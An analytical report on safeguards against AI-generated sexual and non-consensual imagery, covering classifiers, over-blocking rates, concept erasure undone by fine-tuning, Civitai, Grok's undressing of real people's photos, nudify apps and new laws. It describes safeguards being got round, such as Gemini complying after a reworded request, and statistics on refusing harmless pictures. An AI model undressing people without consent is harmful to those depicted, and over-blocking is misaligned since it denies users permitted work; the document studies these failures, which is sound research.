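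Real users, however, choose their prompts deliberately and learn from refusals. In October 2026, researchers reported that they could still get current OpenAI and Google image models to produce nudity, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), which summarizes Ars Technica's coverage.

### Photographs of real people

DALL·E 3 took only text. When OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in 2025, users could also upload a picture and have the model transform it, which OpenAI listed among the new risks. A service that accepts photographs has to check the upload and the prompt, both separately and together. A holiday snapshot and a request to change someone's outfit are each harmless, but the combination may amount to undressing a stranger. Images 2.5 has a combined check for malicious edits.

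After a French politician posted a photograph of a Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab, the Guardian tested which clothing chatbots would remove from pictures. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok both removed a woman's hijab when asked. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Both chatbots refused to remove a woman's dress, and ChatGPT's stated reason was that this would expose her body. Grok then offered a "less explicit version", which might have shown her in underwear.

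Those refusals protect against nudity but don't account for consent. A woman who wears a hijab may find a picture of her uncovered hair a serious violation, and a rule about exposed skin won't prevent it. The picture isn't sexual in the ordinary sense, so it falls outside most definitions of NCII, but like NCII, it is wrong because she didn't consent to it.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini first refused on the grounds that it could not alter a real person's appearance without permission, then made the change after the Guardian reworded the request. The woman in the picture was AI-generated, so no one's permission was needed. A consent rule is hard to automate because a program can't reliably tell a real person from an invented one, or a user's own portrait from a photograph of an ex-partner.

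### Finding child abuse images in uploads

Consent and context matter less for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so a service can look for it directly. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes checking uploads with hash matching to find copies of known abuse images and with a classifier from Thorn to find new ones.

Outsiders rarely learn how well such classifiers work. Some developers train them on real abuse images under strict controls, and others use indirect signs such as nudity and apparent age. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* points out that the indirect method can miss abuse images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. Companies that buy a classifier usually can't find out which method it uses or how often it misses AI-generated CSAM.

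In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier for detecting child sexual abuse images and published its detection rates in *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026). OpenAI had trained and tested it on images from past cases in partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out a large racial gap in the detection rates. The main detection signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often as images of children in the other groups.

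Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. Other providers don't publish theirs, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers are better or worse than OpenAI's.

### Harmless pictures that get blocked

Every check also blocks some acceptable pictures, a problem called over-blocking. After all of OpenAI's improvements, DALL·E 3's classifier still wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless pictures in its general test. The rate for ordinary users may have been much lower, since a test set can contain unusually many difficult pictures.

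Even a low error rate affects many people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), users create four billion images a week with its models. If one request in 10,000 were a determined attempt to get a sexual picture, and the checks failed as often as Sunburst's did in the test, about 2,000 forbidden pictures would reach users each week. If the checks also blocked one harmless picture in 1,000, they would block about four million a week, or roughly eleven for every sexual request they stopped. The rates of one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 are invented, but harmless requests would vastly outnumber sexual ones at the real rates too.

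Some over-blocking is deliberate. OpenAI counted medical pictures with nudity among the harmful outputs of early DALL·E 3 and used them to improve its safeguards. A doctor who wanted a diagram of a breast examination would have called the refusal a mistake, but the system was working as OpenAI intended. The same problem arises with breastfeeding pictures and life drawings wherever a company forbids nudity in general, and a more accurate classifier would block them more consistently.

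Classifier errors also cause over-blocking, and the best measurements of these errors concern pictures of women. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, the classifier supplied with LAION-5B had by far the largest bias against such pictures. It is meant to filter training data, but a picture check with the same bias would withhold holiday and sports pictures of women far more often than similar pictures of men.

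Prompt filters can wrongly block queer subjects too. The word "lesbian" is common in pornography titles, but a blocklist that contains it will also stop a request for a lesbian couple's wedding card. A classifier that reads the whole request can avoid this mistake if its training examples include enough ordinary uses of the word. Measured error rates are much harder to find for queer subjects, breastfeeding and art than for women.

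Complaints from users fill some of the gap, but they are weak evidence. In *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user reports that the company's API refused to put a woman in a sundress, labelling the request "sexual", while ChatGPT accepted the same request. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) mentions a tester's report that Google's filters block harmless creative work and still let explicit pictures through. One system can easily make both errors, because a classifier that responds to the wrong features will be too strict with some pictures and too lenient with others.

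OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no rate of over-blocking. Every prompt in their tests was an attempt to get a forbidden picture, so a service that refused every request would have scored perfectly. OpenAI could add 1,000 harmless requests to the same test, including life drawings, breastfeeding leaflets, swimwear and same-sex weddings, and publish the share it blocks for each subject. If the overall rate were 1%, a test of that size would measure it to within about 0.6 percentage points.

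## What happens after a model's weights are released

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer refuse a request, withhold a picture or close an account. The download can include a prompt filter or a picture check, but these help only users who want to avoid sexual pictures, since others can remove them.

*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten of the most downloaded Stable Diffusion models, including versions that users had fine-tuned. No model refused requests for sexual and violent pictures. On average, a commercial classifier rated only 35.5% of the pictures safe. The figure ranged from 18% for one fine-tuned version to 55% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest of the ten. Stability AI had filtered that model's training data and trained it to resist unsafe requests, so some protection may have survived the release. The model's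 trouble with drawing bodies may also have raised its score.

Measures built into the weights last longer than separate checks because users can't just switch them off. A model that never learned from explicit pictures needs further training before it can draw them well, and that takes suitable pictures, time and some skill. *HOSE* (2026) nevertheless classes both data cleaning and external filters as surface-level patches, on the grounds that users can often get around them by prompting or fine-tuning. This seems too harsh on data cleaning, since fine-tuning a model is much more work than leaving out a filter.

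### What people built on Stable Diffusion 2

Kamachee and colleagues looked for lasting effects of data filtering on Civitai, the model-sharing site. They counted the fine-tuned models that users had built on three generations of Stable Diffusion and tagged as NSFW. They also reported the ratio of NSFW models to others, from which one can work out the last two columns here:

| Base model | NSFW models | Other models, roughly | NSFW share |
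|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 76,000 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x, filtered data | 186 | 900 | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 28,000 | 41% |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer NSFW models than version 1, and about 80 times fewer models of every other kind. Most of the drop in NSFW models came from people avoiding version 2 altogether, perhaps because it produced poor images of people or because its new text encoder made their old prompts work less well. The NSFW share of models, which fell by half, is a better measure of how filtering affected sexual use than the number of NSFW models.

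The rebound with XL is harder to interpret. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual pictures, although XL's technical report gives no details. If Civitai's founder was right that Stability AI had filtered XL's data too, a filtered model still became a favourite base for models that generate sexual images.

### Nudity that returns after harmless fine-tuning

Concept erasure is also built into the weights, so downloaded copies keep it. Fine-tuning may undo it, though, even when users have no interest in nudity. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned the model on harmless cartoons, and found that it produced nudity again.

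They fine-tuned in two ways. One changes the model's weights directly. The other, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a grid of weights $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the add-on is the product of two much thinner grids:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. If $d$ and $k$ are both 1,000 and $r$ is 16, the add-on has 32,000 numbers to train instead of a million. People can share the add-on as a small file and attach it to their own copies of the model.

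The experiment had three steps:

1. Erase nudity, either with ESD or with SDD, a method that trains the model to treat a forbidden word like an empty prompt.
2. Fine-tune for 5,000 steps on one of three sets of cartoon pictures. The Pokémon set shows no humans. The Naruto set, from a Japanese animated series, does. The third set comes from Danbooru, a site for anime drawings, and includes some suggestive pictures. The researchers checked all three sets for exposed body parts.
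3. Generate pictures from prompts that range from explicit to merely suggestive, and use NudeNet to count those with exposed body parts.

| Erasure and fine-tuning method | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, direct changes | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, add-ons | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
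| SDD, direct changes | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, add-ons | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

In the first row, which serves as a control, fine-tuning the original model on cartoons slightly reduced nudity. The cartoons therefore weakened the erasure rather than teaching the model anything explicit. The suggestive drawings weakened it most, but even pictures of Pokémon had some effect.

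Fine-tuning also raised the share of pictures that NudeNet flagged on harmless prompts, from 1% after SDD with an add-on to between 5% and 19%. Kim and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, because the detector sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for breasts. When they applied ESD directly and then fine-tuned with an add-on on Pokémon, the protection held, and the share of pictures that NudeNet's classifier rated unsafe went from 9.2% to 8.9%.

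Nudity returned early in fine-tuning, before the model had picked up the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues think the weights first drift back toward their original state. To test this, they subtracted the add-on trained only on Pokémon from the original, unerased model. The model then generated less nudity, even when prompted for it, so the add-on had apparently encoded the reverse of the erasure.

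Their remedy, Modular LoRA, prevents the fine-tuning from learning this reversal. The developer stores the erasure as its own add-on, detaches it during fine-tuning, and attaches it again when the model runs:

$$W^{\star} = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W^{\star}_{\text{ft}}$$

- $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ is the add-on that suppresses nudity.
- $\Delta W^{\star}_{\text{ft}}$ is the cartoon add-on, trained while the safety add-on was detached.

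Across the three sets of cartoons, nudity averaged 6.1% with ESD and 1.8% with SDD when the safety add-on was detached during fine-tuning, compared with 17.1% and 29.1% when it stayed attached. This method suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, or an illustrator who wants cartoons without unexpected nudity. It offers little protection in an open release, because anyone who wants nudity can leave off the add-on, just as they can leave off an external filter.

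The researchers also fine-tuned FLUX.1, a newer open-weight model whose developer has not described its safety training. When asked for signed portraits, the original model included a signature in 3% of pictures. After training on Pokémon pictures, none of which had signatures, the fine-tuned model included one in 25%. They also report more explicit pictures after fine-tuning, but show only selected examples.

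### How well erasure can resist fine-tuning

Other groups have found the same weakness. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), published two months earlier, describes a model from which the concept of cars had been erased. After fine-tuning, it drew a car when asked for an aeroplane. Four of the seven erasure methods tested were vulnerable to this kind of error, while the other three, including SalUn, appeared robust. *The Illusion of Unlearning* reports that erased concepts return even after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts.

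Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, tried to make erasure last. Their method, ResAlign, rehearses fine-tuning while it erases. It repeatedly makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy, measures how much harmful ability has returned, and adjusts the original to reduce that. With the terms rearranged, it minimizes:

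$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \beta\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) + \alpha R(\theta)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the erased model, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ for the weights of the fine-tuned copy.
- $L_{\text{harm}}$ is lower when the model is worse at reproducing sexual pictures.
- $R$ measures how far the model has moved from the original on harmless prompts.
- $\alpha$ sets the importance of preserving ordinary pictures, and $\beta$ the importance of safety after fine-tuning.

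When $\beta = 0$, this is ordinary erasure, which is based only on the model's current state. Li and colleagues vary the pictures, learning rate and fine-tuning method between rehearsals so that the model doesn't become resistant to only one combination of these.

On I2P's sexual prompts, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity in 36.0% of pictures. The researchers then fine-tuned the erased models on two harmless collections for only 200 steps, with one picture per step:

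| Method | Before fine-tuning | After the first collection | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

AdvUnlearn looked much safer than ESD before fine-tuning, but less safe than ESD after fine-tuning on the second collection. ResAlign slightly reduced the quality of ordinary images, with an FID of 18.2 compared with 16.9 for the original model.

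The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, put eleven erasure methods through harmless fine-tuning. RECE and UCE held up best, while AdvUnlearn and Forget-Me-Not did worst. They scored robustness as:

$$\text{Robustness} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the rise in harmful output after fine-tuning. A score of 0.5 means no change, though it is easy to misread as half the safety remaining. ESD scored 0.68 after general fine-tuning, which by this formula means its harmful output fell slightly. It averaged 0.29 after fine-tuning with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi. If $\Delta$ is in percentage points, as the benchmark's safety score implies, a score of 0.29 corresponds to a rise of less than one point, far smaller than the rises Kim and colleagues measured.

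Deliberate fine-tuning on sexual pictures is harder to resist. Li and colleagues doubt that any model can resist it completely, because it amounts to learning a new task, and these models learn new tasks well. Creţu and colleagues found the same limit in filtered models when they fine-tuned theirs on pictures of children. Developers can still make such fine-tuning slower and more expensive. Kamachee and colleagues cite an erasure method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while the model could still learn from harmless pictures.

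### Model-sharing sites

Most users don't need to do this work themselves, because others have shared their results. Civitai, the largest site for such models, opened in late 2022. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes an easy-to-use web interface with large sample pictures, where users could rate, like and comment on models. The site carries a lot of ordinary material, including art styles, game characters and clothing.

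In tests by Schneider and Hagendorff, pictures of public figures were mostly too unrealistic to be useful for abuse. Add-ons trained on photographs of one person make the likenesses realistic enough. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, nearly all on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 2,000 models the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women.

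These are counts of models and downloads, not of abusive images. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. They judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description, and many descriptions hinted at sexual use. But people can also use a model of an actor's face for parody or fan art, and they can make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) with a model that has no sexual label.

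For a time, users could also commission what they couldn't find. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 paid requests posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% asked for an add-on, which the buyer could reuse indefinitely. The researchers classed 48% of all requests as NSFW, and the weekly share passed half in September 2024. Payments averaged $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for others.

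The 48% depends on a broad definition of NSFW, which counted any request with at least one example picture showing partial nudity or graphic violence. When the researchers ran the pictures through OpenAI's moderation service, it flagged sexual content in only 23% of the requests that had pictures.

Real people were the subject of 323 requests, and 289 of those concerned women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, which Civitai's rules forbade, but requesters may have disguised others. The site was supposed to attach a notice to requests for real people, limiting them to non-sexual and non-commercial use. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests but only 58% of the sexual ones. Civitai banned all requests for real people in August 2024, but some continued to appear.

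In three cases, the requester claimed to be the subject. In a fourth, other users objected to the request, and the requester replied that the pictures showed his wife. The site had no way to check, and if the claim was true, his wife could not confirm it or refuse the request.

### Pressure from payment companies

In May 2025 Civitai banned models that recreate real people, in response to new regulation and pressure from payment processors. 404 Media, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography. Because it covered likenesses rather than sexual content, the ban targeted the abuse more directly than a general ban on NSFW models would have.

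Users then organized to save the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for AI models of all kinds. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but the site took nearly five months to remove some of the models, despite repeated requests. But the uploads were only about a seventh of the models Hawkins and colleagues had counted. If most of the others did not reappear elsewhere, the ban made such models considerably harder to find.

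In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for words that often appear in the names of models for making NCII or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They found more than 29,000 models, mostly on Civitai. One of the search words was "realistic", so the total is a poor measure of how many were made for abuse.

### From image models to video models

Kamachee and colleagues trace the abuse to the developers. They argue that a small number of photorealistic models, trained on pornography and released openly with weak safeguards, made most AI-generated NCII possible after 2022, and that the same pattern is now recurring with video. In both cases, models became much more realistic, developers released them openly, and then add-ons and simple apps let people without technical skills target anyone whose photographs they had.

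Reports of abuse grew along with the tools. The American clearing house for child exploitation received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, though these include other uses of AI, such as writing guides to grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds and removes abuse material, counted about 265 times as many photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024.

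To see which video models people use, the researchers counted mentions and videos on Reddit and Civitai for the ten most popular open-weight families. Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the results in sexual Reddit forums and 40% in ordinary ones. On Civitai, Wan alone accounted for 94% of the sexual videos.

This is good evidence that sexual use is concentrated in a few models. The link to weak safeguards is less clear. Wan also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos on Civitai, so its dominance among sexual videos there mostly reflects its general popularity. The developers of nearly all ten families, including those whose models had little sexual use, reported almost nothing about safeguards. Alibaba was one of the few to mention filtering its training data for NSFW content, in a single sentence. The researchers also use sexual content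 as a proxy for NCII, which they couldn't count directly, and much of that content may be lawful.

Keeping a model closed makes effective safeguards possible, but the company still has to use them. In late December 2025, people used the image-editing feature of xAI's Grok to undress real people in photos, producing 7,751 sexualized images in the peak hour. xAI controlled the model and could have blocked the requests.

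### The case for open release

Much of what outsiders know about safeguards comes from studying models with open weights. Kim, Li, Alam and their colleagues could not have run their experiments on a model available only through a company's website. OpenAI publishes detection rates for its own services, but nobody outside the company can inspect the model to learn why a safeguard fails.

People whom hosted services turn away can also use open models. A painter who wants references for a life study can run one at home, and so can sex workers who generate pictures of themselves, like those in the study by Mink and colleagues. Schneider and Hagendorff call for stronger safeguards but add that blanket bans on nudity also create problems. Running a model locally protects privacy too, since a clinic can adapt a patient's photograph for a leaflet without sending it to a company. Nobody can withdraw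 or alter the local model halfway through the work.

Kamachee and colleagues accept much of this. They don't regard open-weight models as harmful on balance, and they acknowledge that making consensual sexual pictures takes the same or nearly the same abilities as making abusive ones. They want developers to filter, erase and test before releasing a model.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that one developer's restraint can help even while older, less restricted models circulate. They use research on piracy to answer the opposing view, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. In one study, removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%, although determined users could still find the pirated copies. Kamachee and colleagues expect a similar effect with NCII because many of the perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. The comparison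 is imperfect, since people who give up on piracy can buy the film, while abusers have no legal substitute. Still, added difficulty prevents harm if it makes a teenager give up before producing an image.

Stable Diffusion 2 is evidence for the sceptics' view, at least for image models. Stability AI filtered the training data, and people who wanted sexual pictures kept using version 1 until Stable Diffusion XL arrived, because the filtered model gave them no reason to switch. A developer's restraint should matter more when a new model is far better than anything already in circulation, as the first realistic video models were, because abusers then have to accept worse results or do the additional training themselves.

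### What developers do before release

Makers of open-weight image models describe their safety measures only briefly. Stability AI mentions filtered data and safety training for Stable Diffusion 3 but doesn't explain the training, and the Qwen Team mentions an NSFW filter.

Even less is documented for video models. Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports and licences of the ten families for five measures: filtering sexual content from training data, safety training or erasure, tests of sexual capabilities, staged release, and a licence term prohibiting NCII. Five licences had such a term, which is hard to enforce for an open-weight model. No developer reported safety training, erasure or a staged release. The researchers wrote to all ten and received one short reply, which mentioned unspecified filtering and testing.

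A staged release would let developers learn from misuse while they can still act on it. They could first offer the model and a fine-tuning service on their own servers, and publish the weights only after fixing the problems they find. Small laboratories may not be able to afford this. Testing a model after fine-tuning it is cheaper, and it is the more realistic test for an open model, but none of the ten developers reported doing it.

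Since 2025, Arkansas's attorney general has been able to sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards" in place.

Image developers deserve some credit, since nudity did not become more common across the 17 open-weight models that Friedrich and colleagues independently tested. But the researchers tested the models as released, before users had fine-tuned them.

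## Permitting some sexual images and forbidding others

Data filters, concept erasure and image checks mostly act on nudity or sexual content. A company can instead allow sexual images but forbid those that show children or real people who haven't consented. This rule targets harm more closely than a ban on nudity does. But to apply it, the company has to know whether the person in the image exists, how old they are and whether they consented.

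### What a picture can't show

A photorealistic nude of a woman may show the user, a stranger whose photograph the user uploaded, or no real person, and the picture could look the same in each case. A service could compare the face with photographs of celebrities, but to recognize private people it would need a database of everyone's faces. It also can't reliably tell from the picture how old the woman is or whether she consented.

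A service therefore has to rely on what it knows about the request and the user:

| What the service checks | What it can learn | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded photographs | The picture will probably show a particular person | Whether that person is the user, or agreed |
| Names in the prompt | The user wants a known person | Whether an unnamed person is real |
| Age of the account holder | The user is an adult | Anything about the person in the picture |
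| Confirmation from the person shown | That person agreed | Whether someone put pressure on them |

The simplest precaution is to refuse photographs. One developer of a text-to-image tool for sexual content told Mink and colleagues that users request an undressing feature more than anything else. The developer refuses to build one and doesn't allow any uploads, because a user could upload a photograph of anybody. The ban on uploads also excludes people who want sexual pictures of themselves.

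Blocking names mainly protects famous people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-generated sexual images on the forum 4chan, found that 56% of the people targeted were not celebrities, and that the share was 60% in videos.

Age checks on accounts are meant to keep minors away from sexual pictures, but they could also keep out some abusers who are minors themselves. Schools have reported students using undressing apps on classmates, most of them female, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

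The most direct way to check consent is to ask the person in the picture. A service could require that person to confirm from their own account and submit a live photograph to match against the picture. The service would then store proof of identity alongside sexual pictures, and a leak could do great harm. A controlling partner could also force someone to confirm.

### What companies allow

Most large companies avoid these questions by forbidding sexual pictures of anyone. Virginia's attorney general argues in a lawsuit that most major developers design their products this way to prevent non-consensual images (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Mink and colleagues cite Google's Gemini policy among those that restrict sexual content in general.

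OpenAI treats sexual writing and sexual images differently. Mink and colleagues list it among the mainstream companies that have begun to support sexual content through age-verified accounts, and one of their interviewees understood its guidelines to permit written erotica. But in its September 2026 tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI still counted sexual images as forbidden output. The distinction is reasonable because a story about a real person, though it can be abusive, won't be mistaken for a photograph.

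Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, took the opposite course. It advertised that its chatbot Grok would answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, and in August 2025 it launched a "spicy" mode for generating sexual pictures and videos. The company says that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok, but in principle it permits other sexual images.

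### The Grok case

Problems with real people's photographs predate spicy mode. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-generated NCII, cites a 404 Media report from May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in pictures on the social network X.

According to the Virginia lawsuit, Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) dates the editing feature to late that month. Anyone on X could now reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to alter it. The results appeared publicly, with thousands in the peak hour.

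Some of the images showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The exact number is uncertain because apparent age is hard to judge, but there were a great many.

In January 2026, Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and other countries opened or widened investigations. The company then limited image generation and editing to paying users. Payment makes users easier to trace, but it doesn't show whether the person in a photograph consented. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

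That month, X also announced changes to stop people from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Virginia calls these statements false or misleading, because users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images remained on Grok's platform.

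According to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, X blamed users for the images they requested. In its statement on the lawsuits, the company said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and it reports offenders to the police. Users who made these images are responsible for them, but the company also made choices that made misuse more likely. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

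Virginia's lawsuit quotes company instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" or "girl" as proof that someone is underage. This is correct as English usage, since people often call grown women girls. But a service that allows sexual pictures has to decide what to do when the age is unclear. Refusing would inconvenience some adults who want pictures of adults, while proceeding risks producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

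Grok's failure is weak evidence against allowing sexual pictures of invented adults. The damage on X came from combining permissive rules on sexual content with a tool for editing other people's photographs. A service could avoid most of that damage by generating sexual pictures only from text, or by editing photographs without sexualizing them.

In early December 2026, the European Commission was still investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle reports that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that X rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other offences, including failing to give researchers access to public data.

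Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation and a court order against further ones. One of its central claims is that the companies misrepresented their safeguards to the public. The courts have not yet tested these allegations.

### Undressing apps

Grok gave everyone on X an ability that specialized websites and apps were already selling. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025), an investigation for Indicator with Santiago Lakatos, estimated that undressing websites earn up to $36 million a year. Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites reviewed, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. These companies could therefore make the business much harder to run by withdrawing their services.

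Traffic has not fallen since. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reported more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, and more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools on Meta's platforms that year. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) described an analysis that found over 38 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2026. The two lists may contain different sites, so the figures don't prove that traffic almost quadrupled.

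The numbers for phone apps are much larger. For Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), researchers set up four test accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. The accounts had access to 135 "nudify" apps, and parental controls made no difference. People have downloaded these apps, which have made $3.9 billion, 5.5 billion times.

This does not show growth from Indicator's $36 million, which covers websites and a single year. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the count of 135 also includes apps that only add bikinis or lingerie. The apps have 5.5 billion downloads, so most users presumably wanted them for something else. The finding about the test accounts is more solid, since Apple and Google both forbid such apps.

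Nudify apps are harder to police and count when they are disguised. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that are disguised as ordinary tools and reveal an undressing feature after installation.

Estimates of how common this abuse is vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Mantzarlis cites a Save the Children survey in which one in five young people in Spain reported being the target of a deepfake nude while still a minor. Young people may face far more of this abuse than adults, but the surveys' questions may also have differed. Both surveys miss victims who never found out about the images.

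### What the law forbids

A law can target the person who makes or shares an image, the tool that produces it, or the model inside the tool. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 focuses on sharing. It criminalizes knowingly publishing, or threatening to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including an AI-generated image. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

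The Act's offences concern publication and threats, although University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) describes it as criminalizing creation too. Someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private doesn't break this law, though state laws may apply.

The same article reports a study of 282,154 posts on 4chan and 78,308 on Reddit from June to November 2025, soon after the Act passed. Many users knew the rules prohibited what they were doing but continued. This is discouraging, but the study ended before platforms had to remove images on request, so it can't show whether that part of the Act works.

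American free-speech law may also complicate enforcement. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that older legal grounds for restricting sexual images fit AI-generated ones poorly, even those that show a real person. Unlike a defamatory statement, such an image doesn't necessarily assert that the person did what it shows. It also doesn't disclose private material taken from the victim.

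Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. Britain's Crime and Policing Act also has an offence covering tools, but it concerns sexual images of children. Digital Watch reports that the government is legislating on tools that undress adults, and The Next Web reported in mid-2026 that the government planned to ban them by the end of the year.

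The European Union's ban on undressing tools is the most detailed of these measures. Earlier EU law dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, as matters of privacy and transparency, according to Euronews (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a direct prohibition to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

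Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out the new wording. A company may not put an AI system on the market if either of these conditions holds:

- The system's purpose is to generate NCII or CSAM.
- Such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The ban applies to users of an AI system only if their purpose is to make such material. An illustrator who gets a forbidden picture by accident doesn't break the rule.

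The EU accepts that the ability to generate images has more than one use. According to the regulation's introductory text, the ban should not prevent companies from developing that ability. Companies must instead control what their products do with it, and the suggested safeguards include cleaning data, training a model to refuse, and filtering prompts and output.

The ban on NCII covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. The person's consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Some examples show where this puts the line:

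| Picture | Within the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude of a colleague who hasn't agreed | Yes | Identifiable person, intimate parts, no consent |
| The same colleague in a swimsuit | No | Intimate parts stay covered |
| Cartoon nude of the colleague with an impossible body | No | Not realistic |
| Realistic nude of an invented adult | No | No identifiable person |
| Sex worker's nude picture of herself | No | She consents |
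| Anatomical simulation for a patient who has agreed | No | The patient consents |
| Existing nude photograph with a new background | No | The edit exposes nothing more |
| Realistic sexual picture of an invented child | Yes | The rule on CSAM includes wholly synthetic images |

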